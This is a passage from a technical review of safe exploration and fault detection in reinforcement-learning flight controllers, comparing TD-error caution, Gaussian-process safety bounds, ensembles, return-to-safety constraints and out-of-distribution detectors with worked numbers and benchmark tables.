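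With γ = 1, a constant error in the value estimates cancels out of the temporal-difference error at every step except the last, which has no next estimate to cancel it. If a controller overvalued every moment of an hour's flight by 50 points, the mistake would show up only at the last step. Gehring and Precup set γ to 1 in all three of their experiments.

An error shared by every action does not change which action the controller picks, but an error confined to one region of flight does. Suppose the controller overvalues all of slow flight by about the same amount. Transitions within slow flight produce little TD error because the errors in successive value estimates cancel, while the first transition into it produces a large positive TD error. The update removes this discrepancy by raising the value of the action that led there, so the TD error falls while the overvaluation spreads.

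Fujimoto and colleagues show that Bellman error is only loosely connected to value error. With γ = 0.99, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error from about 0.5 to 100. They then ran tests on simulated robots whose physics and policy were deterministic, so TD error and Bellman error were identical and noise could not explain a mismatch between Bellman error and value error. They compared a method that minimises the Bellman error directly with fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly fits its values to a target held fixed during each fit. The table shows the mean squared Bellman error and the value error, as a fraction of the average true value, for a simulated humanoid.

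| Method | Training data | Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct minimisation | From the policy itself | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Direct minimisation | From a very noisy version of the policy | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | From the policy itself | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | From a very noisy version of the policy | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisy data, direct minimisation had a Bellman error thousands of times smaller but a value error six times larger, partly because of missing data. If a recorded flight enters a state and the data include no step out of it, nothing constrains the estimate for that state, so a learner can choose whatever value makes the previous prediction look right.

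This result should be applied to C with care, because Fujimoto and colleagues compared whole value functions, whereas C compares actions under a single value function. They also found a strong correlation between Bellman error and value error when they evaluated one algorithm on data from the policy itself, which is close to how a SARSA controller learns. And C is mainly meant to measure how much outcomes vary. The result does show that a small TD error doesn't prove the controller's value estimates are accurate in a region.

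### An avoided action keeps its bad mark

The controller updates C only for the action it takes. Suppose strong gusts happen to strike the first few times it lowers the nose in slow flight, and C for that action falls to −8 when the true figure is −2. The rule now avoids the action, so the estimate stays at −8. If chance had made C too high instead, the controller would have kept using the action, and the errors would have corrected the estimate.

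Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, studies this asymmetry, called the Hot Stove Effect. A learner that pursues options it rates highly and avoids those it rates poorly corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. Denrell proves that the bias remains even if the learner keeps sampling the poorly rated option, but less often.

Random moves therefore correct such errors slowly. In the helicopter experiment, the controller acted at random on one step in twenty and had 256 actions, so it tried a given unfavoured action about once in 5,100 visits to a state. At a learning rate of 0.002, halving an error in C takes about 350 tries. If the controller kept a separate table entry for each state, those tries would take nearly 1.8 million visits. Shared features speed this up, since a try in one state also adjusts the estimate in similar ones.

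Wrongly marking an action as bad usually only reduces performance. It becomes a safety problem when that action is needed for recovery. A controller that learned during a few rough minutes to avoid lowering the nose would not lower it to recover from a wing stall. Starting C well below zero, the remedy for untried actions, gives every action this kind of bad mark from the start.

### Seeking large errors instead

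Curiosity-driven exploration reverses the sign of the bonus, rewarding a learner for what it fails to predict. Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL*, do this with TD error in a method called QXplore. It trains two value functions. The first learns the task in the usual way. The second learns to maximise the absolute TD error of the first, so its policy steers towards places where the first is wrong. Each policy gathers its own experience, and the two share data. Using separate value functions keeps the curiosity reward out of the task's value estimates, much as Gehring and Precup keep caution out of theirs.

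The benefit shows when rewards are rare. In one test, a simulated running robot earned nothing until it had moved five units forward, which takes several hundred steps. QXplore reached an average reward of 300 after 10,000 episodes. None of the three published methods in the comparison had reported reaching that level, though they used a different base algorithm. In a variant of the test, the robot lost a point per step if it strayed more than one unit from the start, but gained 100 per step once it was five units away. QXplore clearly beat a method that seeks unfamiliar states, because the penalties raised the TD error and so drew the explorer toward them.

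That behaviour is wrong for an aircraft, where the penalty might mark the edge of the flight envelope. Late in training, the explorer also began approaching the reward threshold and stopping short, or crossing it back and forth, because those moves kept the errors high. Simmons-Edler and colleagues contrast their "risky" exploration with Gehring and Precup's approach, and warn against using their own method where failures have real consequences unless the designer adds constraints or uses signed errors.

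The sign of a temporal-difference error shows whether an outcome was better or worse than expected. *Subjective functions* (2025) describes this as a key advantage, because a learner that seeks positive errors moves away from states that turn out worse than expected. But the average signed error is just the Bellman error, which shrinks as the estimates improve, so it gives less warning over time, even in a region that is always turbulent. In QXplore's test on the running robot, the signed version solved the task but did much worse than the unsigned one.

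*Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* acknowledges that an explorer that seeks large absolute errors may get stuck on random rewards, which keep producing errors after the learner knows their average. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports the same problem with a curiosity reward that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, which equals the raw prediction error. He later proposed rewarding the drop in error after each update, but that is also unreliable, because a single update can produce a large drop even where there is nothing to learn.

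### Which sign suits which situation

Whether a learner should seek or avoid large temporal-difference errors depends partly on how much of E[δ²] comes from wrong estimates and how much from randomness. Seeking them makes sense when they come mostly from wrong estimates and mistakes do little harm, as in a simulator with little randomness. Each visit then reduces the error, and a crash only requires a restart. Avoiding them makes sense when they come mostly from randomness, since further visits would teach the controller little, and when an unlucky outcome could destroy the aircraft.

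The harder case is a real aircraft whose controller has not learned something it needs, such as how the nose responds when the load is further aft. Seeking the error is dangerous, but the controller will not learn the response if it avoids the error. C would have the same value in ordinary turbulence, so the controller cannot use it to detect this situation.

Gehring and Precup answer that a cautious controller gets more practice because it survives longer. A controller with a 1 per cent chance of crashing at each step lasts 100 steps on average, and one with a 0.1 per cent chance lasts 1,000, so each of its flights yields ten times as much data. Their helicopter results compare flight time by episode, so the cautious controller gets the full benefit of those extra steps. In a simulator, where steps take computing time and crashes do no damage, a comparison at equal numbers of steps would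 be fairer and might narrow the gap. On a real aircraft, the tighter limit is on the number of crashes, so counting by episode is right.

However, the argument assumes that the extra data cover what the controller has yet to learn. Gehring and Precup expect a cautious controller to start with actions that lead to familiar states and to widen its range as its estimates improve. Its range can widen while C still reflects poor estimates, because practice then raises C and opens up new actions. The widening stops once randomness accounts for most of C, or once a low C keeps the controller from practising at all. The most cautious helicopter controller ended with an inferior policy, as one would expect if its extra flying time went into situations it had already mastered.

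## What other measures keep exploration near what the controller already knows?

TD-controllability can give the same reading for a gusty manoeuvre the controller has flown thousands of times and for a smooth one it has barely tried. Several other methods are meant to measure the controller's lack of knowledge directly, using distance from stored experience, statistical confidence bounds, or the disagreement between several trained models. Another approach is to check whether the aircraft could still return to a safe state.

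### Distance to stored experience

In García and Fernández's PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), the controller keeps a memory of cases, each made up of a state, the action taken there and an estimated value. In a new state, it finds the nearest stored state by straight-line distance. If that distance is below a threshold θ, the new state counts as known and its risk is 0. Otherwise the risk is 1, and a teacher, which is an existing controller that is safe but performs poorly, flies the aircraft until it returns to a known state.

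The controller first learns to copy the teacher. When it recorded everything the teacher did, it still kept crashing a simulated helicopter after 100 flights and 600,000 cases. PI-SRL instead lets the controller fly and adds a case only when the teacher has to step in. With a limit of 49,735 cases, the controller then hovered without crashing.

In the second stage, the controller adds random noise to its stored actions. The designer sets the risk parameter σ, the standard deviation of this noise, very low at first and raises it step by step. A new action replaces the old one only if the whole flight scored within 5 per cent of the best so far and the action's TD error was positive. PI-SRL therefore uses distance to decide whether the controller should fly, and TD error to judge its actions afterwards.

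García and Fernández tested this on a helicopter with twelve state variables and four continuous controls, in wind. A flight lasted 6,000 steps unless the helicopter crashed. Drifting more than 20 metres from the target or tilting more than 30 degrees, for example, counted as a crash. They set θ to 0.3, the average distance between successive states when the teacher flew. The scores below are penalties, so closer to zero is better. The learning methods' scores are averages over 5,000 flights in each of ten runs.

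| Controller | Average score per flight | Crashes while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −78,000 | Does not learn |
| PI-SRL, σ = 0.0009 | −36,000 | None |
| PI-SRL, σ = 0.009 | −15,100 | Few |
| Evolutionary method that won a 2009 competition | −14,300 | Significantly more |

The cautious setting more than halved the teacher's penalty without a crash. Raising σ enough to get close to the best score crashed some helicopters, and raising it further caused more crashes without improving the score.

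The method's weak point is its distance measure. García and Fernández assume that nearby states call for similar actions and that similar actions have similar effects. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, object that nearby states may not be similarly safe. For example, two states may differ by only 2 metres per second of airspeed, with one just above stall speed and the other below it. Straight-line distance also combines metres with metres per second, so the choice of units affects which states count as near. Because the risk depends only on the state, an untried action in a known state has a risk of 0, and only σ limits how far the controller strays from the stored action.

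Safety depends as much on the teacher as on the distance from known states. In a car-parking test, García and Fernández tripled the random noise in the steering after the copying stage. The car then hit the wall repeatedly, even with the exploration noise σ set to zero and the teacher taking over whenever the car reached an unknown state.

### Confidence bounds that grow outward from a safe start

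A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function at untested points and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The standard deviation is small near past tests and grows with distance from them. A designer can use the model to predict an action's safety margin and test the action only if a pessimistic estimate of that margin is positive.

Suppose an aircraft starts each trial in level flight at the same speed, and the controller chooses how many degrees to move the elevator. The margin is the lowest airspeed in the next few seconds minus the minimum the designer allows. Before any test, the designer assumes a margin of 0 with a standard deviation of 5 m/s, and gusts that change each measurement by about 1 m/s. The correlation between margins is 0.9 for movements one degree apart and 0.71 for movements two degrees apart.

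The controller tests a movement of 2 degrees and measures a margin of 8 m/s. The prediction for another movement with correlation ρ is then

mean = 25ρ × 8 / (25 + 1)

variance = 25 − (25ρ)² / (25 + 1)

For 3 degrees, the mean is 22.5 × 8 / 26 = 6.9 m/s and the variance is 25 − 22.5² / 26 = 5.5, which gives a standard deviation of 2.35. The lower bound, two standard deviations below the mean, is 6.9 − 4.7 = 2.2 m/s. The bound is positive, so the controller may try 3 degrees. Suppose it does and measures a margin of 7 m/s.

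| Movement | Tests so far | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | 2° | 6.9 | 2.35 | 2.2 | Try |
| 4° | 2° | 5.5 | 3.6 | −1.7 | Reject |
| 4° | 2° and 3° | 5.5 | 2.25 | 1.0 | Try |

The second test leaves the predicted margin for 4 degrees unchanged, but the decision changes because the uncertainty is smaller. If the test at 3 degrees had given only 4 m/s, the lower bound for 4 degrees would have been −2.2, and the controller would still have rejected that movement. A movement far from any test has a lower bound of 0 − 10 = −10, so this method treats untried actions as unsafe by default, whereas TD-controllability started at zero treats them as safe.

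SafeOpt, published in 2015, uses this test to choose which points to try. According to the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), it was the first algorithm of its type, and it is designed never to try an unsafe point. Among the points that pass, it considers those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set if tried, and picks the one with the widest confidence interval. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that a method needs both kinds of point because a search aimed only at enlarging the safe set keeps trying points on its border after the set has stopped growing, and a search for only the best point can stop enlarging the set too soon.

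Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a modified SafeOpt on a real Parrot AR.Drone. In each five-second test flight, the drone had to move to a point one metre away using a fixed pair of controller settings. The algorithm chose among 10,000 pairs, some of which were certain to cause a crash. It started from a stable but sluggish pair and found a much smoother and faster one in 30 flights, none of which fell below the safety threshold. An ordinary Bayesian search would have begun with an unstable pair, because the model was most uncertain there.

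The result is encouraging because the drone was real, but the guarantee behind it is weaker than it may appear:

- A normally distributed quantity falls more than two standard deviations below its mean about 2.3 per cent of the time. If 30 tests all sat exactly on the bound and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe test would be about half. Most tests sit well inside it.
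- The bound applies to the average margin. An action with an average margin of 0.5 m/s can pass, but gusts with a standard deviation of 1 m/s would push the margin below zero in about 31 per cent of flights.
- The designer has to choose the correlations in advance. If the real margin changes more abruptly than they allow, as it may near a stall, the standard deviation is too small.
- The quadrotor experiment measured safety by a performance score, on the reasoning that unstable controllers usually score badly. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several separate safety constraints, which suits an aircraft with limits on speed, load and attitude.

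SafeOpt is also not guaranteed to find the best safe action. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out that SafeOpt can never reach that action if unsafe points separate it from the starting set. Computation also limits the method. Exact predictions require inverting a matrix with one row per test, which is trivial for 30 tests but slow for many thousands. With 100 values for each setting, two settings give 10,000 combinations to consider, and four give 100 million. The standard method also assumes that the function doesn't change over time. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) adds a margin to allow for change.

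### Learning a model and proving stability

SafeOpt tests whole controllers and needs to reset the aircraft between tests. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) instead applies confidence bounds to the aircraft's motion, so the controller can evaluate individual actions. It combines a known approximate model with a Gaussian process that learns the model's errors.

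Their definition of safety relies on a Lyapunov function, v, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a ball in a bowl. If v falls at every step from every state where it is below some level c, the system stays below that level and eventually settles at the target. The states where v is below c then form a *region of attraction*.

The model cannot predict exactly where an action will lead, so the controller checks the worst case. Suppose v is 4.0 now and the model predicts 3.2 after the action, with an uncertainty of 0.5. A computer can check only a grid of states, so v must fall by more than a set margin, say 0.2, to cover the gaps between them. The worst case is 3.7, which is below 4.0 − 0.2 = 3.8, so the action passes. With an uncertainty of 0.7, the worst case would be 3.9 and the action would fail. The policy may use only actions that pass this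 test. To collect data, the controller can also try other actions, as long as the model shows that the system will stay inside the current region of attraction. The algorithm then updates the model and looks for a policy with a larger region.

If the assumptions hold, the estimated region lies inside the true one with a chosen probability. This guarantee is stronger than a low predicted error because it covers everything that follows from the action, not just the next step. Berkenkamp and colleagues showed the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, which never fell over during learning.

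The assumptions are demanding, though. The motion must be deterministic, which excludes gusts. The designer needs a bound on how sharply the motion can change, a model whose confidence intervals are correct everywhere, a suitable Lyapunov function and an initial policy that is stable near the target. The main obstacle for an aircraft is the size of the grid. Ten values for each of the helicopter's twelve state variables would make 10¹² grid points, and the method must check every one inside the region.

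### Disagreement within an ensemble

Large neural networks can learn from far more data than an exact Gaussian process can handle, but a single network gives no standard deviation. A common remedy is to train several networks, called an *ensemble*, with different starting weights or different samples of the data. Their predictions should agree where data is plentiful but can differ where it is sparse, so the spread of the predictions serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

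Suppose five models predict the lowest airspeed after an elevator movement, and the minimum allowed is 50 m/s. For a familiar movement they predict 61, 60, 62, 61 and 61 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.7. For a harder pull they predict 58, 47, 60, 52 and 55 m/s, with a standard deviation of 5.1. The average for the harder pull is 54.4, which is above the minimum, but two standard deviations below that average is 44.2, so the controller rejects the pull. A rule based on the lowest prediction, 47, would reject it too.

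Unlike TD error, disagreement between the models can distinguish a lack of data from turbulence. With enough flights through gusty air, all five models learn the same average outcome and their disagreement shrinks, while the individual errors stay just as large. Training and prediction take roughly five times as much computation as with a single model.

An ensemble can consist of value functions or of models of the aircraft's motion. Value functions are easier to add to an existing controller, but if every member trains toward the same target, they can all learn the same wrong value and show no disagreement. The same weakness lets TD errors cancel between neighbouring states. Motion models avoid this problem because they learn from measured next states, but the controller then has to simulate ahead to check whether a disagreement matters for safety.

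Neither kind comes with a guarantee like those for Gaussian processes, because no theorem shows that the members must disagree where data are missing. The replay experiments by Carrasco-Davis and colleagues support separating epistemic uncertainty from noise but did not test safety.

### A way back

Moldovan and Abbeel require a policy that can return the system to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. The other measures track how well the controller knows a state, but the system may be unable to return even from a state the controller knows well. A poorly known state can also be harmless if the same actions lead out of it under every plausible model.

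The algorithm checks the requirement by planning with the average of all the models it treats as possible. The average alone is misleading. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a path home is open and a 20 per cent chance that it is permanently blocked. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.8, so a controller that keeps trying always gets home eventually. In reality, there is a 20 per cent chance that it never does. The algorithm corrects for this by subtracting a penalty for each uncertain move, which lowers the estimated chance of return from 100 per cent to 60. This errs on the safe side, since the estimated chance of failure is now 40 per cent, twice the true figure.

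The algorithm first finds the best way home from every state. It then finds the most informative exploration that keeps the estimated chance of return above the required level.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested this on a simulated rover crossing 2 square kilometres of real Martian terrain. The rover could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could get trapped in craters. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps and how long each step took to plan.

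| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution therefore helped learning, as Gehring and Precup argued for their helicopter. But the map had only 5,000 squares, and planning still took several seconds per step on 2012 computers. An aircraft has far more states, and its controller may have to choose actions many times a second.

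*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) replaces the probabilities with a limit on how much an action's outcome can change per unit of distance between states. Suppose the limit is 1.5 and the controller knows where an action leads from one state. From a state 2 units away, the same action must lead to somewhere within 3 units of that known outcome. Each further observation gives another region of possible outcomes, and the true outcome lies where all the regions overlap. The action is safe if every state in the overlap has a known way back, for example to a hover.

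This gives certainty without statistics, but only for a system without randomness and only if the limit is correct. Setting the limit too high only slows exploration, but setting it too low removes the guarantee. A designer who measured it in ordinary flight could easily set it too low for flight near a stall, where a slight increase in angle of attack can cause a large loss of lift.

### An action tried twice in calm air

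The measures differ most for actions the controller has hardly tried. Suppose the aircraft is 20 metres low in calm air. The controller has raised the nose twice, and the aircraft responded the same way each time without trouble.

With the earlier value estimate of −8 and target of −5.5, the two absolute TD errors are 2.5 and 2.25. After these two tries, C still depends mostly on the starting value the designer chose. If C starts at 0, it is now about −0.05, and the action looks almost perfectly predictable. If C starts at −4, it is now about −3.97, and the action looks as unpredictable as before. In calm air, the correct long-run value of C is 0.

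The Gaussian process from the elevator example gives a clearer answer. After two measured margins of 8 m/s, it predicts a margin of 7.8 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.7 m/s, so the controller can safely repeat the action. The small standard deviation comes from assuming that gusts add only about 1 m/s.

Mitta and colleagues' method makes fewer assumptions and gives a much more cautious estimate. It counts how often each action has led to each state, and uses those counts to calculate both an expected risk and the uncertainty of that risk. If the designer starts with the equivalent of one safe and one unsafe outcome, two safe tries give an expected risk of 25 per cent with a standard deviation of 19 points. Using Cantelli's inequality, the method can then establish with 90 per cent confidence only that the risk is below 83 per cent. After 50 safe tries, this bound falls to 8 per cent.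 Counting takes little computation, but each combination of state and action needs its own counts, so experience with one elevator movement does not improve the risk estimate for another.

The table includes two other cases: an action tried thousands of times in turbulence and one the controller knows will end in a crash.

| Measure | Two tries in calm air | Thousands of tries in turbulence | Certain crash |
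|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute TD error | Depends on starting value | Large error | No error |
| Distance to stored cases | Known state | Known state | Assumes that no known state is a crash |
| Gaussian process | Small uncertainty | Very small uncertainty | Negative margin |
| Outcome counts | Large uncertainty | Very small uncertainty | Risk near 100% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Depends on training | Very little | Very little |
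| Ability to return | Safe if a way back is known | Safe if gusts cannot block the way back | No way back |

Ensemble disagreement has the same limitation as TD error in the last column, because five models can all predict the same crash and so show no disagreement. Disagreement measures safety only when the controller combines it with a prediction of the outcome, as in the airspeed example.

TD error has one advantage over the Gaussian process. The variance formula above uses the positions of the tests but not their results. If the two margins had been 2 and 14 m/s instead of 8 and 8, the TD error would be different, but the Gaussian process would give the same prediction and standard deviation unless the designer also revised the assumed noise.

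The published helicopter tests do not show which measure is better in flight, because neither test included the other's method and the setups differed. Unlike Gehring and Precup's controller, PI-SRL used continuous controls and started from a working teacher.

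## When do these measures fail because conditions have changed?

A running average of TD error, a store of cases and a trained model are all built from past data, so they can mislead when the aircraft flies in conditions different from those that produced the data. This difference is called a *distribution shift*, and several kinds occur in flight.

### Kinds of shift in flight

| Shift | What changes | What the controller may notice first |
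|---|---|---|
| Simulator error | The real aircraft responds differently from the simulated one | Small, steady prediction errors from the first flight |
| Icing | The wing gives less lift and more drag, and stalls at a higher speed | A slow loss of airspeed or climb at the usual power |
| Moved centre of gravity | The nose responds more sharply or more sluggishly to the elevator | Errors mainly when the elevator moves |
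| Jammed surface | Commands to one control have no effect | Sudden errors after each command |
| Sensor bias | The readings are wrong but the aircraft itself is sound | Readings that look plausible singly but do not fit together |
| Changed policy | The controller enters states it used to avoid | Possibly nothing |

The last shift can occur without any fault. A controller that learns to fly faster approaches will meet states that its earlier, slower approaches never reached. C also depends on the policy that follows each action, so an average built up under the old policy does not describe the new one. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes the same problem for a controller that plans with a trained predictor. The current policy determines which states the predictor must evaluate, but the predictor was trained on data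 from a different policy.

### A running average reacts slowly

Gehring and Precup used an α′ of 0.002 for the helicopter. If the controller kept C in a table, it would take about 347 visits to a state-action pair to halve the weight of the old value (0.998³⁴⁷ ≈ 0.5). At 50 decisions a second, that takes about 7 seconds even if every decision is the same action in the same state, and nearly 12 minutes if that combination comes up only once in a hundred steps.

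The controller's own learning also weakens the signal, because Q corrects most of a new, constant error before the average, C, has moved much. Q learns ten times faster than C and removes half of such an error in about 35 visits. Suppose a shifted load lowers the target for one action by 10 points and adds no randomness. The first TD error is −10, and each later one is 2 per cent smaller. If C started at 0, it would fall to about −0.8 after some 127 visits and then rise back towards 0.

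A jammed elevator may not change C. In the running example, the aircraft was 20 metres low, the controller had learned that raising the nose was worth −7.5, and gusts made the TD error either +2 or −2. Suppose the elevator jams and the aircraft stays 20 metres low on average. The reward is −2 and the next estimate is again −7.5, so the average TD error is −2 + 0.9 × (−7.5) + 7.5 = −1.25. If the gusts still add or subtract 2, the errors are −3.25 and +0.75. Their average size is 2, the same as before the jam.

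A signed average would reveal this fault by moving from 0 to −1.25. A model that predicts pitch would reveal it sooner. If a working elevator moves the nose by 2 degrees and gusts move it by only 0.2, the first failed command produces an error ten times the usual size.

The controller can calculate TD error and model error only after it has acted and observed the next state, so a warning from one step can protect only the steps that follow. It can calculate distance to stored cases or disagreement within an ensemble before it acts, but those measures help only if the situation looks unfamiliar. For example, they would miss a jammed elevator in level flight, because that situation does not look unfamiliar.

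### New conditions that look familiar

Some changes affect neither the controller's observations nor its reward. Suppose a hard landing cracks a wing spar. The aircraft flies as before, no sensor measures the load on the spar, and the reward depends only on altitude. Until the wing fails, the observed states and rewards are the same as they would be with an intact spar, so the TD error is also the same.

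In other cases the readings do change, but the controller treats the new state like an old one. Gehring and Precup's helicopter controller scored each state variable separately, so if it had often flown fast and often banked steeply, but never both at once, C would look as good for the combination as for ordinary flight. Neural networks have a related weakness. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake et al., 2022) cites a proof that ReLU networks, a common type, give overconfident predictions for extreme inputs.

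A controller that chooses predictable actions stays close to level flight, so it collects the least data at steep bank angles. A strong gust can still roll the aircraft to those angles, whatever the controller does. Ten hours of flight at 50 decisions a second gives 1.8 million steps. If one step in 100,000 is at more than 40 degrees of bank, the controller has 18 steps of experience there, or about a third of a second.

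### Tests outside the training conditions

Charpentier and colleagues compared an ensemble with three other ways for a neural network to estimate its uncertainty. *Dropout* switches off random parts of one network and compares the outputs. *Deep kernel learning* feeds a network's features into a Gaussian process, and an *evidential network* estimates how much training data lay near the current input. They added each method to DQN, a neural version of Q-learning, and trained each version five times on each of three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft.

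The first test replaced the state with pure random noise. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network detected the noise very reliably, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. This is a bad result for the ensemble because pure noise differs from the training data far more than an iced wing differs from a clean one, so it should be easier to detect. Ensemble disagreement also did not shrink steadily during training; only the evidential network's uncertainty estimate did.

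They then disturbed the states, the actions or the transitions by varying amounts. The two better methods consistently gave higher uncertainty estimates when the states were noisier. Disturbed actions were the hardest to recognise, and none of the four methods has a theoretical guarantee for them. Of the three disturbances, these most closely match a damaged or jammed control on an aircraft.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on more realistic faults in the spacecraft-landing task. The detectors learned from 30 fault-free runs of a trained controller. They then had to find nine kinds of fault, with 20 runs for each kind. Each run lasted 500 steps, and the fault began a third of the way through.

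The main score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a faulty step as more abnormal than a fault-free one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Mittag and colleagues compared each faulty step with the same moment of a fault-free run, because some detectors' scores drift upward even when nothing is wrong. One detector scored 0.90 when they compared the later part of each run with the earlier part, but only 0.54 when they compared matching moments.

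The table gives the result of the best detector for each of seven faults. The flight equivalents are rough. An alarm could come at most 334 steps after the fault, and a run with no alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

| Fault | Flight equivalent | Best AUROC | Average delay of that detector (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in readings | Noisy sensor | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sudden shift and wider spread in readings | Large sensor bias | 0.997 | 0 |
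| Stuck actuator | Jammed surface | 0.919 | 45 |
| Larger movement at every step | Change in weight or control response | 0.927 | 297 |
| The same change, building up slowly | Ice accumulating | 0.869 | 326 |
| Delayed readings | Lag in the air-data system | 0.697 | 323 |
| Changed response to one action only | Moved centre of gravity | 0.636 | 334 |

Detectors found large sensor faults easily but had much more trouble finding changes in how the craft responds. In the last row, the best detector never raised an alarm. Small changes were also hard to find. When the fault increased the craft's movement at each step by 15 per cent, the best detector for this fault scored only 0.61, compared with 0.93 for an increase of 120 per cent. A load that made an aircraft's nose 15 per cent more responsive might therefore go almost unnoticed.

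These figures come from one controller in one simulator, and Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration of the benchmark. The sensor results may not carry over to flight, because the researchers added the sensor faults to the recordings afterwards. A real controller would steer by the false readings, which would also change the aircraft's motion.

### Prediction error as a fault detector

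PEDM, the detector with the best average score in that benchmark, measures prediction error. It trains several models of the craft's motion, samples possible next states from each, and measures how far the closest sample is from the actual next state. It averaged 0.874, while ensemble disagreement averaged 0.720. If the elevator jams while the craft is in a familiar state, the models may all make the same wrong prediction about how the nose will move, so measuring their disagreement would miss the fault.

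PEDM's alarm was nevertheless the slowest of the eight, with an average delay of 272 steps. Its threshold was the highest score in a fault-free dataset, and most faulty steps scored below it.

A later study shows how much the alarm threshold matters. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained controllers for each task. The main comparison used four kinds of fault: noisy readings, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. For nearly all the detectors, they set the threshold so that 5 per cent of fault-free steps would trigger the alarm.

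| Detector | AUROC | Average delay (steps) | False alarms when catching 95% of faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 27.1 | 35% |
| Prediction error, one model | 0.911 | 11.8 | 24% |
| Prediction error, several models (PEDM) | 0.917 | 12.5 | 22% |
| Calibrated and smoothed transition score (ACTI) | 0.958 | 11.1 | 13% |

ACTI uses one model to predict forward in time and another to predict backward. It compares their combined score with the normal score for that moment of the run, then averages over 20 steps. Its advantage was largest for the weakest faults, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827. The backward model added nothing measurable. A version with only the forward model separated faulty from normal steps at least as well and raised the alarm about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version.

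At 50 steps a second, a delay of 12 steps is about a quarter of a second, which might be soon enough to hand over to a backup. But an alarm that goes off on 5 per cent of normal steps would give two or three false alarms a second. Even an alarm that fired at random at that rate would go off within about 20 steps of a fault on average, or somewhat later if its false alarms came in clusters. The short delays are therefore weaker evidence than the AUROC scores. A usable system would need a higher threshold or several alarms in a row, and both add delay.

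Simple statistics may be enough to detect many changes in conditions. The detector in *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only the average of a run and its similarity to a summary of the training data. It was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong alternatives and used roughly 600 times less computation.

Neither benchmark by Mittag and colleagues included TD error, so the case for it as a fault detector is less direct. One advantage of TD error is that it includes the reward. When only the reward changed in the 15-detector study, none of the detectors' scores changed, because none used the reward. The score of a simple running-sum test that did use it rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the change grew. If fuel is part of the reward, TD error might also detect that an aircraft is burning more fuel than usual, even when its motion looks normal.

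*To Err is Robotic* (2024) uses TD error to help a robot notice its own failures. If the robot tries to grasp what looks like a handle and ends up holding nothing, the value of the new state is lower than it expected, so the TD error is negative and the robot tries another strategy. As with the jammed elevator, the sign of the error matters. The method also relies on an accurate value for the state after the failure. An empty gripper is a familiar state, but ice on an aircraft's wings may not be. A failed grasp also does little harm, so the robot can safely learn of it afterwards.

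An alarm based on value estimates may also detect an error without showing when it began. *RoboValue* (2026) tests for this by checking whether the sharpest drop in a robot's estimated value coincides with the start of an error. In flight, knowing when the trouble began can help to identify its cause, such as the last configuration change or entry into cloud.

*Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta for Real-World Predictive Knowledge Architectures* (2019) describes a TD learner that adjusted a separate learning rate for each input. When random noise replaced the readings from four elbow sensors, the learning rates for those inputs became much smaller than when all the sensors worked. The smaller rates show which sensors are broken, which a single TD error cannot do, but only after the learner has had time to adjust.

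A monitor can correctly detect unfamiliar conditions while the controller is still safe. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) changed the gravity, pole length and pole mass in the pole-balancing task. In many settings, the motion differed greatly from the training data, yet the controller kept the pole well within its limits. It coped with changes in mass but did worse as gravity increased. They therefore propose predicting the safety margin itself, with an error bound.

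### Why conformal prediction loses its guarantee

*Conformal prediction* calculates such a bound from past errors without assuming that they follow any particular distribution. Suppose a model predicts airspeed, and the designer records its error on each of 99 flights that it did not train on. The 90th smallest error is 3 m/s. If the next flight is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than 3 m/s.

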